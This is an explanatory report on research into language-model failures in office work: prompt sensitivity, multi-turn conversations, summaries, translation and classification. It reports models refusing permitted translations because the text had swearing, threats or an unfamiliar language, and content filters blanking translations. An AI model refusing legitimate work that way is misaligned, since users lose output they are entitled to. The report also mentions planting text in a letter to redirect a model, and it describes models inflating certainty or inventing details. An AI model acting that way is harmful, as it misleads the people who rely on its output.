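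Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. They scored the answers both by conventional rules and by asking another language model whether they matched the correct answer. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was about half a point when a model judged the answers. Using a model as the judge also made the rankings of the models much more stable. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little between templates under either method.

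Kostić and colleagues' results offer some support for this view. On questions about Wikipedia passages, replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 4.0 points when the answer had to match exactly, but by only 1.6 points on a measure that gives credit for paraphrases.

However, Hua and colleagues' own human check shows that average scores can stay stable even when answers to individual questions change with the wording. Annotators marked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the responses were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, the model was right with some wordings and wrong with others. On a set of very hard science questions, only 52% had responses that were all correct or all incorrect.

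The researchers treat 73% agreement as high, and 12 wordings do give a model many chances to change its verdict. If each wording independently had a 2.6% chance of producing a different verdict from the usual one, all 12 would agree 73% of the time. But the disagreements are probably concentrated in harder questions, where that chance would be higher.

Early studies seem to have exaggerated how much wording affects overall accuracy. With clear prompts and fair scoring, the average is mostly stable, which is what matters to someone comparing models. But wording still affects individual cases. If a change in wording causes a customer's privacy complaint to be filed under "delivery", that customer isn't helped when the same change causes another letter to be filed correctly.

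People's answers also depend on how a question is put. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same labelling instructions to people and to five open models. The people rated how offensive texts were or identified the emotions in them, under ten versions of each instruction, with ten annotators for each text and version. Both people and models changed their answers when the researchers altered the set of labels or their format. This is reasonable, because different options make it a different question. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the people less than the models.

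The comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, because the researchers chose some of the instructions for having changed the models' answers most. The tasks were also subjective, and the models were not the leading ones of their day. Still, the difference matters in an office, because a manager learns from supervising people to expect confusion from an ambiguous instruction but has little reason to expect it from a misspelt one. Researchers who use models to label data face a related problem, since their conclusions can depend on the labelling prompt.

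### Requirements revealed gradually

People often begin with a vague request and add details as they think of them. A clerk might ask for a reply to the washing-machine letter, then mention that the company has already apologised, and then that its policy allows only a partial refund. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding details this way works as well as giving them all at once.

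The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. One arithmetic problem became a question about how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages about how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A small language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on every instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

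Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instruction was spread over several messages instead of given in full at the start. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance. Splitting the instruction therefore lost little information, and the drop came from spreading the pieces over several messages.

Most of the decline was in reliability. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from run to run. For each instruction, the researchers measured a model's aptitude by the score it reached in its best 10% of runs, and its unreliability by the gap between that score and the score at the bottom 10%. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. With gradual instructions, the best and worst runs on the same task differed by about 50 points.

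The scoring, if anything, favoured the gradual conversations, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best one (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). The simulated user also never changed or omitted a requirement, so real conversations may go worse. Few real users give their requirements in such small pieces, but a smaller experiment with two models suggests that this doesn't matter much, because unreliability rose sharply even when the instruction came in just two parts.

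The researchers attribute the problem to several behaviors. Models tend to produce a full answer before they have the necessary information, filling the gaps with assumptions. When new details arrive, they build on that answer even if it was wrong. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. In the clerk's case, a model might promise a full refund in its first draft and keep some form of that promise even after the policy comes up.

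Turning off the randomness helps much less when instructions arrive gradually than when a single request contains them all. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs shrank from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete instructions, but was still about 30 points with gradual ones. Small differences early in a conversation have more chance to grow, because each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next.

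Newer models have reduced the problem but not solved it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was greatest in Python programming, where some models lost only 10–20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. Giving instructions gradually lowered the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least with gradual ones.

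They also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were to blame. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Replacing the replies helped a great deal when models had to issue commands to other software but did harm when they had to write code, perhaps because earlier drafts of code are worth keeping. Some of the differences probably came from running the model again, but when the researchers compared edited and unedited replays for one model, the edited ones did better on average. Earlier replies do seem to mislead models, but removing all of them can also make results worse.

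Two other studies found similar effects in more specialised settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that, in systems that look up documents before they answer, asking questions gradually increased run-to-run unreliability by 47%, although the best runs stayed about as good. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs while the requirements grew over eight messages. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later messages rarely restored it. Similarly, a clerk who asks for a series of changes to a letter could find that the fifth change has undone the second.

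*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that developers may be able to train much of this weakness away, but users have the simpler option of putting all their requirements in one message. When Laban and colleagues added a last message that repeated all the requirements, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 93.0 when it had the complete instruction from the start. So once a conversation has gone wrong, the clerk will usually do better to collect the requirements into one prompt and paste it into a new conversation.

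## What goes wrong in summaries?

A summary is meant to leave things out, and what it should keep depends on the reader. A delivery manager reading the washing-machine letter wants the dates and the reason for the delay, while a lawyer wants to know whether the customer has threatened to sue.

Omissions in summaries are hard to count as errors because users differ on which details are necessary. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had annotators check 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Of these, 29.7% skipped at least one speaker's turn entirely, and 73.4% left out at least one detail. The researchers call it unrealistic to count every missing detail, since nobody wants them all, but any gentler standard requires someone to decide which details matter.

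### Types of error

Suppose the customer writes: "The machine came eleven days late. Your driver told me the warehouse had lost it. I think the drum may be damaged. I would accept a partial refund, but if I hear nothing within 14 days I will go to the ombudsman." A summary could go wrong in at least four ways:

| Error | Example from a summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "The customer has sent photographs of the damage." | The letter contains no mention of photographs. |
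| Omission | "The customer would accept a partial refund." | The 14-day deadline is missing. |
| Overgeneralisation | "The company's deliveries arrive late." | The customer describes one delivery. |
| Misattribution | "The warehouse told the customer that the driver had lost the machine." | The driver blamed the warehouse. |

A subtler error is to report a claim as a fact. "The warehouse lost the machine" presents what the driver allegedly told the customer as a finding by the complaints office. Ramnath and colleagues found this error in 20.8% of their summaries. They consider it acceptable in casual settings but a problem when, for example, a bank summarises a client's conversation with an agent.

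Errors such as swapped speakers, changed meanings, wrongly linked details and invented remarks appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, is now old, and some of the errors counted are minor, such as reporting two remarks in the wrong order. But these conversations had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". A meeting with six participants would give a model more chances to credit a statement to the wrong person.

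Older summarisation tools were often extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the source. A simple version scores each sentence by how many of the document's most frequent words it contains, then copies the highest-scoring ones. Such a tool can't invent details, but it can mislead by what it leaves out. If a customer writes "I was going to cancel the order. Your colleague then persuaded me to wait", copying only the first sentence suggests a cancellation. A copied sentence that begins with "she" may also appear to refer to the wrong woman. A language model can avoid these problems by writing new sentences, but it may change the meaning in any of them.

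### Claims broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 summarised full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals, such as *Nature*.

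Two coders looked for three features in the conclusions of the original texts and the summaries:

- a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation to act.

They classified a text as generalised if it had any of these features. A third coder, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 texts and largely agreed with their classifications.

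In one example, researchers found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions to begin with. The numbers were higher for nearly all the models' summaries of them:

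| Model | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the originals' 20% from DeepSeek's 46% and LLaMA's 93%. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, with no statistically significant difference from the abstracts.

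Asking models not to introduce any inaccuracies made summaries worse for every model that received the request except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant more when they try not to, but they didn't test that explanation. They also tried only one wording of the request. Wording can matter a lot, so the result is a good reason not to rely on that sentence but weak evidence that asking for accuracy always backfires.

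They then compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The models' odds would be 4.85 times that, or about 2.08, which is a probability of 2.08/3.08, or 68%. In this example, the models would overgeneralise a little more than twice as often as the experts. The paper's abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely", which treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities.

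The comparison with people covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude. The human authors were experts writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers might exaggerate more.

The design also can't show how many of the broader claims were false, because the coders compared each summary's wording with its source's and didn't judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim. Top medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so a model that only switches to the present counts as overgeneralising. The study shows convincingly that several popular models removed limits that the researchers had put on their claims, but it is weaker evidence of how often this would mislead a doctor.

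### Changes in certainty in newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for a closely related error. The researchers asked models to rewrite text, then used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each rewrite sounded more certain than the original, as when "may cause" becomes "causes", or less certain. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical annotator's did, although the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

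When five models paraphrased single sentences about scientific findings, they changed how certain the claim sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Most models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. In tasks on whole abstracts, including summarising, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The results for whole abstracts are less certain because the researchers had validated their measure only on single sentences.

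Larger models still have this problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the stated certainty of 55.7% of them and raised it in 31.7%. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% but raised it in only 15.1%, so it made claims more tentative about twice as often as it strengthened them. Human-written news about the same findings changed the certainty of 23.9%, though the journalists may have had other information and aims.

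It is unclear why models strengthen claims when they summarise. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may be less sceptical than people of broad scientific claims. But Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between models rating a claim as true and strengthening it. The models may instead have learned the confident style of science journalism.

Two of Belem and colleagues' findings differ from Peters and Chin-Yee's. Setting the temperature to zero increased distortion in every model Belem and colleagues tested, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, though from only 400 summaries at that setting. Instructions also helped in Belem and colleagues' tests. Telling models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced changes in the news task from 64.3%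 to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the tendency to raise the level of certainty. A clerk would therefore probably do better to write "keep words such as 'may' and 'I think'" than "be accurate", though many changes would remain.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Something similar could happen in an office where one summary goes into the case file, another person summarises the file for a manager, and the manager's briefing becomes the basis for a report. "I think the drum may be damaged" could easily become "the drum is damaged" by the time it reaches the report.

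### Unsupported additions

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials. Each model summarised each trial separately for healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only information from the record and to acknowledge missing data.

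One annotator scored 51 of the outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. Factual accuracy, which covered numerical results, averaged 2.29, and the handling of statistical claims averaged 2.73. The models were much better at conveying the statistics than at leaving out material that wasn't in the record. The exact scores are uncertain with such a small sample and a single annotator, but the gap is large.

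An automatic check didn't catch these additions. Williams used a small model to estimate whether the trial record supported each sentence of a summary. Its scores had essentially no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. According to Williams, a medically plausible sentence can pass if it doesn't contradict the record. For example, a summary might correctly explain how a drug works even though the record doesn't.

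Williams also gave the models ten relevant research abstracts per trial as background. This raised the average support score by a statistically significant but tiny 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score doesn't track the most common error, so it's hard to say whether the abstracts made that error less common.

For clinical summaries more generally, Williams cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 190, and rated 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The share of notes affected is higher because each note contains many sentences. If errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination and about 12% would contain a major one. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make these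 shares somewhat lower.

Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, describes a review of 30 studies and notes that reported rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this range may reflect different definitions, since counting faulty summaries gives a much higher figure than counting faulty sentences. Only two of the 30 studies tested a system on data from institutions or populations that hadn't contributed to its development, and only one analysed risks to patient safety. But doctors already receive such summaries. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter that uses a language model to summarise new trials for them.

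### Omissions

Omissions are harder to notice than unsupported additions, which at least appear in the summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary may have no reason to suspect that something is missing. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) try to detect omissions by changing the source.

Suppose the clerk wants to know whether a summary includes the eleven-day delay. The method uses a language model to calculate how probable the summary is, given the real letter. It then repeats the calculation with a copy of the letter in which the delay is three days. If the summary mentions eleven days, its probability should fall. If the summary leaves out the delay, its probability should hardly change. The difference is

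Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where S is the summary, X is the real letter, X′ is the altered copy and ℓ is the average log probability of the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests an omission.

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other didn't. The method's score was the probability that it would rate a random summary missing its chosen fact as more suspicious than a random summary containing it. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. When the method averaged over up to three altered copies, it scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model that did the calculations. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

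However, Δ also changed when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. When they corrected for this in a simpler version of the method with one altered copy, that version's scores fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from wording. Someone must also choose the fact in advance, and a clerk who already knows to ask about the ombudsman can look for the word in the summary. The method would be more useful for checking thousands of summaries for the same kind of fact, such as a deadline.

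Long documents make omissions more likely. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, novels averaging 101,000 tokens and asked for summaries that answered particular questions. The models had the most trouble with fine details, and their performance depended on where in the book the material appeared. Ramnath and colleagues found a similar pattern in much shorter texts, where summaries most often skipped turns from the middle of a conversation. A model may leave more out of a summary of a thick case file than of a one-page letter.

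If some omissions are unavoidable, readers need a way to recover what is missing. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much information a summary removed and how easily a reader can get it back. A complaints office could help readers recover missing details by linking each summary to the original letter.

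### Comparison with human summaries

People make all of these errors too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The summaries covered Chinese web novels, research papers, news stories, recorded scientific talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three annotators ranked one human and five model summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

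Human summaries ranked above the models' in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the material and the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

The original human summaries were public, so the models might have seen them in training. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had 81 people write 120 new summaries without AI tools, and the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew. But these writers had up to two hours per summary, and a clerk with ten minutes per letter might not do as well.

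The researchers also checked the summaries' claims against outside sources, and people again scored higher than the models. When only the source document counted as evidence, people scored lower than the models on science news, where the instructions had invited writers to explain technical terms. People had more often added correct background, which counted as an error under this narrower check. The narrower check is probably right for a complaints file, because a reader could mistake even a correct addition for something the customer wrote.

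Other studies have found that models match or beat people on particular tasks. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites research by Van Veen and colleagues that found models' summaries of radiology reports and clinical records comparable to medical experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from individual biomedical papers in a structured format. The larger models rarely hallucinated, but criticising methods and spotting contradictions remained weak points. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) reports that experts preferred literature summaries from OpenScholar, a system built for that purpose, to those by doctoral students and postdocs.

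Liu and colleagues argue that some earlier studies favoured models because they asked only which summary people preferred, which rewards fluent writing. This can't be the whole explanation, since the human summaries also ranked higher overall in their own study. The difficulty of the material and the effort of the human writers probably also matter. Models don't always write fluently, either. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that their very short summaries of scientific papers varied enormously in length and could be harder to read than the abstracts they were meant to replace.

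## What goes wrong in translation?

A clerk who needs the Polish letter in English can use a dedicated translation system or a general-purpose one. A typical dedicated system is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the source text into lists of numbers, and the decoder writes the translation from them, one token at a time. Developers train both parts on millions of sentences paired with their translations. The user selects the languages separately, so the system treats everything in the input box as text to translate. If the letter contains the question "When will I get my money back?", the system has learned only to translate the question, not to answer it.

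When a clerk asks a language model to translate a letter, the model receives the request and the letter as one sequence of tokens. It has to infer that the clerk wants a translation, which part of the prompt to translate and into what language, and then write only the translation. A model that handles both languages well can still fail at any of these steps.

### Errors from misreading the task

*FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Philippine languages. One model, SEA-LION v3 70B, was given "Tom winked at Mary" to translate into Filipino and wrote a sentence that wasn't in Filipino at all. When it received "Did you hear the lecture in that class yesterday? asked the student", followed by a label for Filipino, it answered the question instead of translating it. Its output began "Sige, narinig ko na", roughly "OK, I've heard it". Someone could also plant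 text in a letter to redirect the model.

The researchers also read 100 failed translations by GPT-4o. They attributed 47 to excess text, 34 to poor instruction-following (including using the wrong language), and 19 to hallucination. Adding one worked example to the prompt generally helped.

In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe similar errors from their work at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. Some models introduced their translations with phrases such as "Certainly!" or explained their choice of words. One model, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, left it unchanged and commented that a fraction needs no translation. Another declined to translate a complaint about opening a file in OneDrive because the complaint contained swearing, and offered to help with a politer version. Models also refused to translate threatening language and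 copyrighted material. A complaints office would probably receive a lot of swearing and some threats, and would need accurate translations of both.

Invented content is harder to notice. One Dutch translation changed "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" to North Korea's programme. The addition may well have been right, but the English source didn't name a country.

Dedicated systems have their own characteristic failure, in which the decoder gets stuck and repeats itself. Vasileva and Sim give an example in which the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") appears more than a hundred times in a row. A clerk who knows no Italian can see that something has gone wrong there, but would not notice anything wrong with a fluent sentence about North Korea.

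The contrast has exceptions. In one collection of faulty output from dedicated German–English translation systems, "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears 104 times as the translation of unrelated text, though Vasileva and Sim suspect that the data are synthetic. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating text too, especially in languages they handle poorly.

### Additions that a good translator would make

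Some additions improve a translation. Vasileva and Sim found that newer models expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers and replaced "A&E" with the Italian for "emergency room". "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner". Translators call this explicitation, and good ones do it on purpose. If the Polish customer mentions a complaint to "UOKiK", it helps an English reader to add that this is Poland's consumer protection authority. But if the translation says the customer complained "in May" when the letter gives no date, the office has a false fact on file.

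Software has trouble telling these cases apart. Vasileva and Sim built a checker that matches each word of the translation to words in the source and flags any two consecutive words that match nothing. They tried it on 197 Italian translations, 22 of which contained small inventions. It caught 17 of the 22 but also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked as containing one, so only 22% of its 76 warnings were right. The five inventions it missed were single words, such as "breathtaking" added to the description of a sea view.

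Only three of the 59 false alarms were strictly explicitation. Most came from faulty word matching or from ordinary differences between the languages, such as an English "get" that needs several words to translate into Italian. A second checker, which estimated overall translation quality, raised no false alarms on this set but found only 18% of the inventions.

### The clean translation rate

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measured how often models produce a translation and nothing else. Their clean translation rate is

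Clean% = (N − |E ∪ W|) / N,

where N is the number of outputs, E is the set of outputs with explanatory text and W is the set in the wrong language. The symbol ∪ means that an output with both faults counts once. If 60 of 1,000 outputs contain explanations, 30 are in the wrong language and 10 of these have both faults, the rate is (1,000 − 80)/1,000, or 92%.

They tested each model on 3,000 texts for each of 22 language pairs, with three prompts. The first only labelled the text, in the form "Polish: [text] English:". The second asked the model to translate the text into the target language. The third added "and only output the target text". The results for five of the models were:

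| Model | Labels only | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 30.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.4% | 72.0% | 90.9% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 83.4% | 68.3% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

A few extra words in the prompt took Gemma from almost never giving a clean translation to nearly always giving one. In one case, it translated a news item about oil prices into Czech and then added a list of vocabulary notes. A language student might appreciate the notes, and a clerk can delete them, but software that copies the output straight into a case file will include them. People can easily forget to ask for only the translation, because dedicated translation systems don't need that instruction.

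The measure is crude because a program looked for words such as "explanation", "indicate" and "analysis", so it could flag a correct translation of a text that uses those words. This may be why even the best models levelled off at about 97%. The rate also doesn't measure accuracy. Fluent text in the right language counts as clean even if the model made it up, or answered a question in the source instead of translating it.

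### How a model starts translating

Researchers have found internal features of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, that seem to start the translation task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each hidden state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They first found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts. They then kept the 45 that pushed the hidden state in almost exactly the same direction as one another.

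To test whether these features cause translation or merely accompany it, the researchers switched some of them off. Doing this in one late layer raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points. They counted any unfaithful output as a hallucination, including empty replies, the wrong language and text left in the source language. Strengthening a single feature cut the rate for English to Chinese from 19.2% to 10.4%. The researchers had found this feature using only Chinese translations, but it also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, so it seems to represent something like "translate now" rather than knowledge of a particular language.

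The stronger feature made the model more likely to write an opening such as "Translation:", which then led it to translate. In Arabic, the share of outputs with such an opening rose from 46% to 77%. The change therefore made the model translate more reliably, but it also added more of these openings, which Vasileva and Sim would count as minor errors.

These results support the idea that starting to translate is a separate step that can fail on its own. But the model tested had 2 billion parameters, and large commercial models presumably fail at this step much less often. The researchers also used the features to choose training examples. This worked well for a larger Gemma model but gave no clear advantage for a Llama model, so other families of models may start translating differently.

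### Languages with little training data

Models generally translate a language worse when they were trained on little text in it. Developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language, so Qian and Scherrer estimated it from the share of a model's vocabulary that appears when it splits sample texts in that language into tokens. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low shares in nearly all the models, and translation scores were also lower for language pairs that included them. Scarce training data is a plausible explanation for the low scores, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

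*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Translate and Microsoft Translator with five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 36 languages. Each system translated 2,100 sentences, mostly about COVID-19, from English and into English. The researchers called a system usable for a language if it passed thresholds on both BLEU and chrF++, automatic scores that measure overlap with a human translation.

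All the systems were usable for widely spoken languages such as Spanish and French, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on about half of these when translating from English. Google scored highest for most languages overall. For 20 languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities, mostly with little training data, the numbers usable for translation into English were:

| System | Usable priority languages |
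|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 |
| Google Translate | 12 |
| Microsoft Translator | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 |

In the other direction, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system. The dedicated systems therefore did better overall, but not by much, and not in every case.

The language models also failed in more varied ways. Claude declined to translate 62% of the sentences from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, often saying it didn't know the language reliably enough. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri, a West African language. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini correctly wrote Kurmanji.

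Some failures came from software around the model. OpenAI's content filters blocked about 27% of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala into English, and the researchers scored these as blank. Excluding the blanks raised its chrF++ score from 39.1 to 50.7. Google scored 47.9 and Microsoft 52.2 on the full set. It's unclear whether the filters misjudged harmless translations or caught offensive text that the model had invented.

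The invented translations could be extreme. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about adding "sunset clauses" to surveillance powers as "The people have ten fingers and ten toes". GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Gemini's translation of a Dinka passage about antiseptic soap said that people "should be killed immediately". A doctor or aid worker would probably notice these errors, but might miss one in another of Gemini's translations from Dinka, which said that the World Health Organization had not yet approved masks against COVID-19. The original said that the organization didn't recommend coveralls. Claude's refusals were much less dangerous than an error like this.

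The researchers examined such errors only in the language models' output, so the study doesn't show whether the dedicated systems' worst translations were equally strange. Google also offers Dinka, and its translations into Dinka scored 4.5 on BLEU, where anything below 10 is almost useless. The researchers also used mostly small, cheap models and turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning.

Dedicated systems can also change without warning. Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. Google says that language models now support Google Translate, so the line between dedicated and general-purpose systems is not always clear.

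### Better averages and stranger failures

Language models translate very well on average in the languages they were trained on. With the best prompt, Gemma 3 27B averaged a COMET score of 0.828 across Qian and Scherrer's 22 language pairs, although it almost never gave a clean translation when simply asked to translate. COMET scores come from a model trained to predict human ratings. Google Translate averaged 0.834, and the larger of two dedicated NLLB systems averaged 0.807.

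The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests systems on new material. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks this year's entries with an automatic score, and consistently places general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while drafts corrected by people averaged 1.3. An automatic ranking may not match human judgement, but *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also reports that machine translations now surpass human reference translations on measures of accuracy. It warns that systems' rankings change with the method of evaluation, because a single score combines several kinds of quality.

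An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a dedicated system scores 80 out of 100 on each of 1,000 letters, with translations that are clumsy but correct. A language model scores 90 on 990 letters and zero on the other ten, where it replies to the customer instead of translating, refuses, or invents a demand. Its average is 89.1, well above the dedicated system's 80. The office might still prefer the dedicated system if nobody will check the translations against the Polish.

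Competition entries may also fail less often than translations a clerk gets from a single request. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write several translations of each passage and then vote on them in pairs, which would probably remove most refusals and stray comments. This method may also place a system higher in automatic rankings than its quality warrants, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*.

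Human evaluation is more reliable, but this year's results don't show how often each kind of failure occurred. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded each as minor or major, but the published data don't record the type of error. An invented demand and a badly mistranslated word could both appear as "major".

Researchers can still find the strange failures by reading the lowest-scoring translations. Vasileva and Sim did this with Chinese, Japanese and Russian output from the 2024 competition, checking the translations that people had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100. They found 54 with content that didn't belong, mostly refusals or explanations.

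## What goes wrong in classification?

Errors are easier to measure in classification than in summaries or translations, because each letter has a correct label under the office's sorting rules. This also makes it easy to compare a prompted language model with a classifier built for the job.

### How a prompted model classifies

The clerk pastes a letter into a prompt, lists the five categories and asks the model to choose one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the model then writes a probable continuation, such as "delivery", as it does for any prompt.

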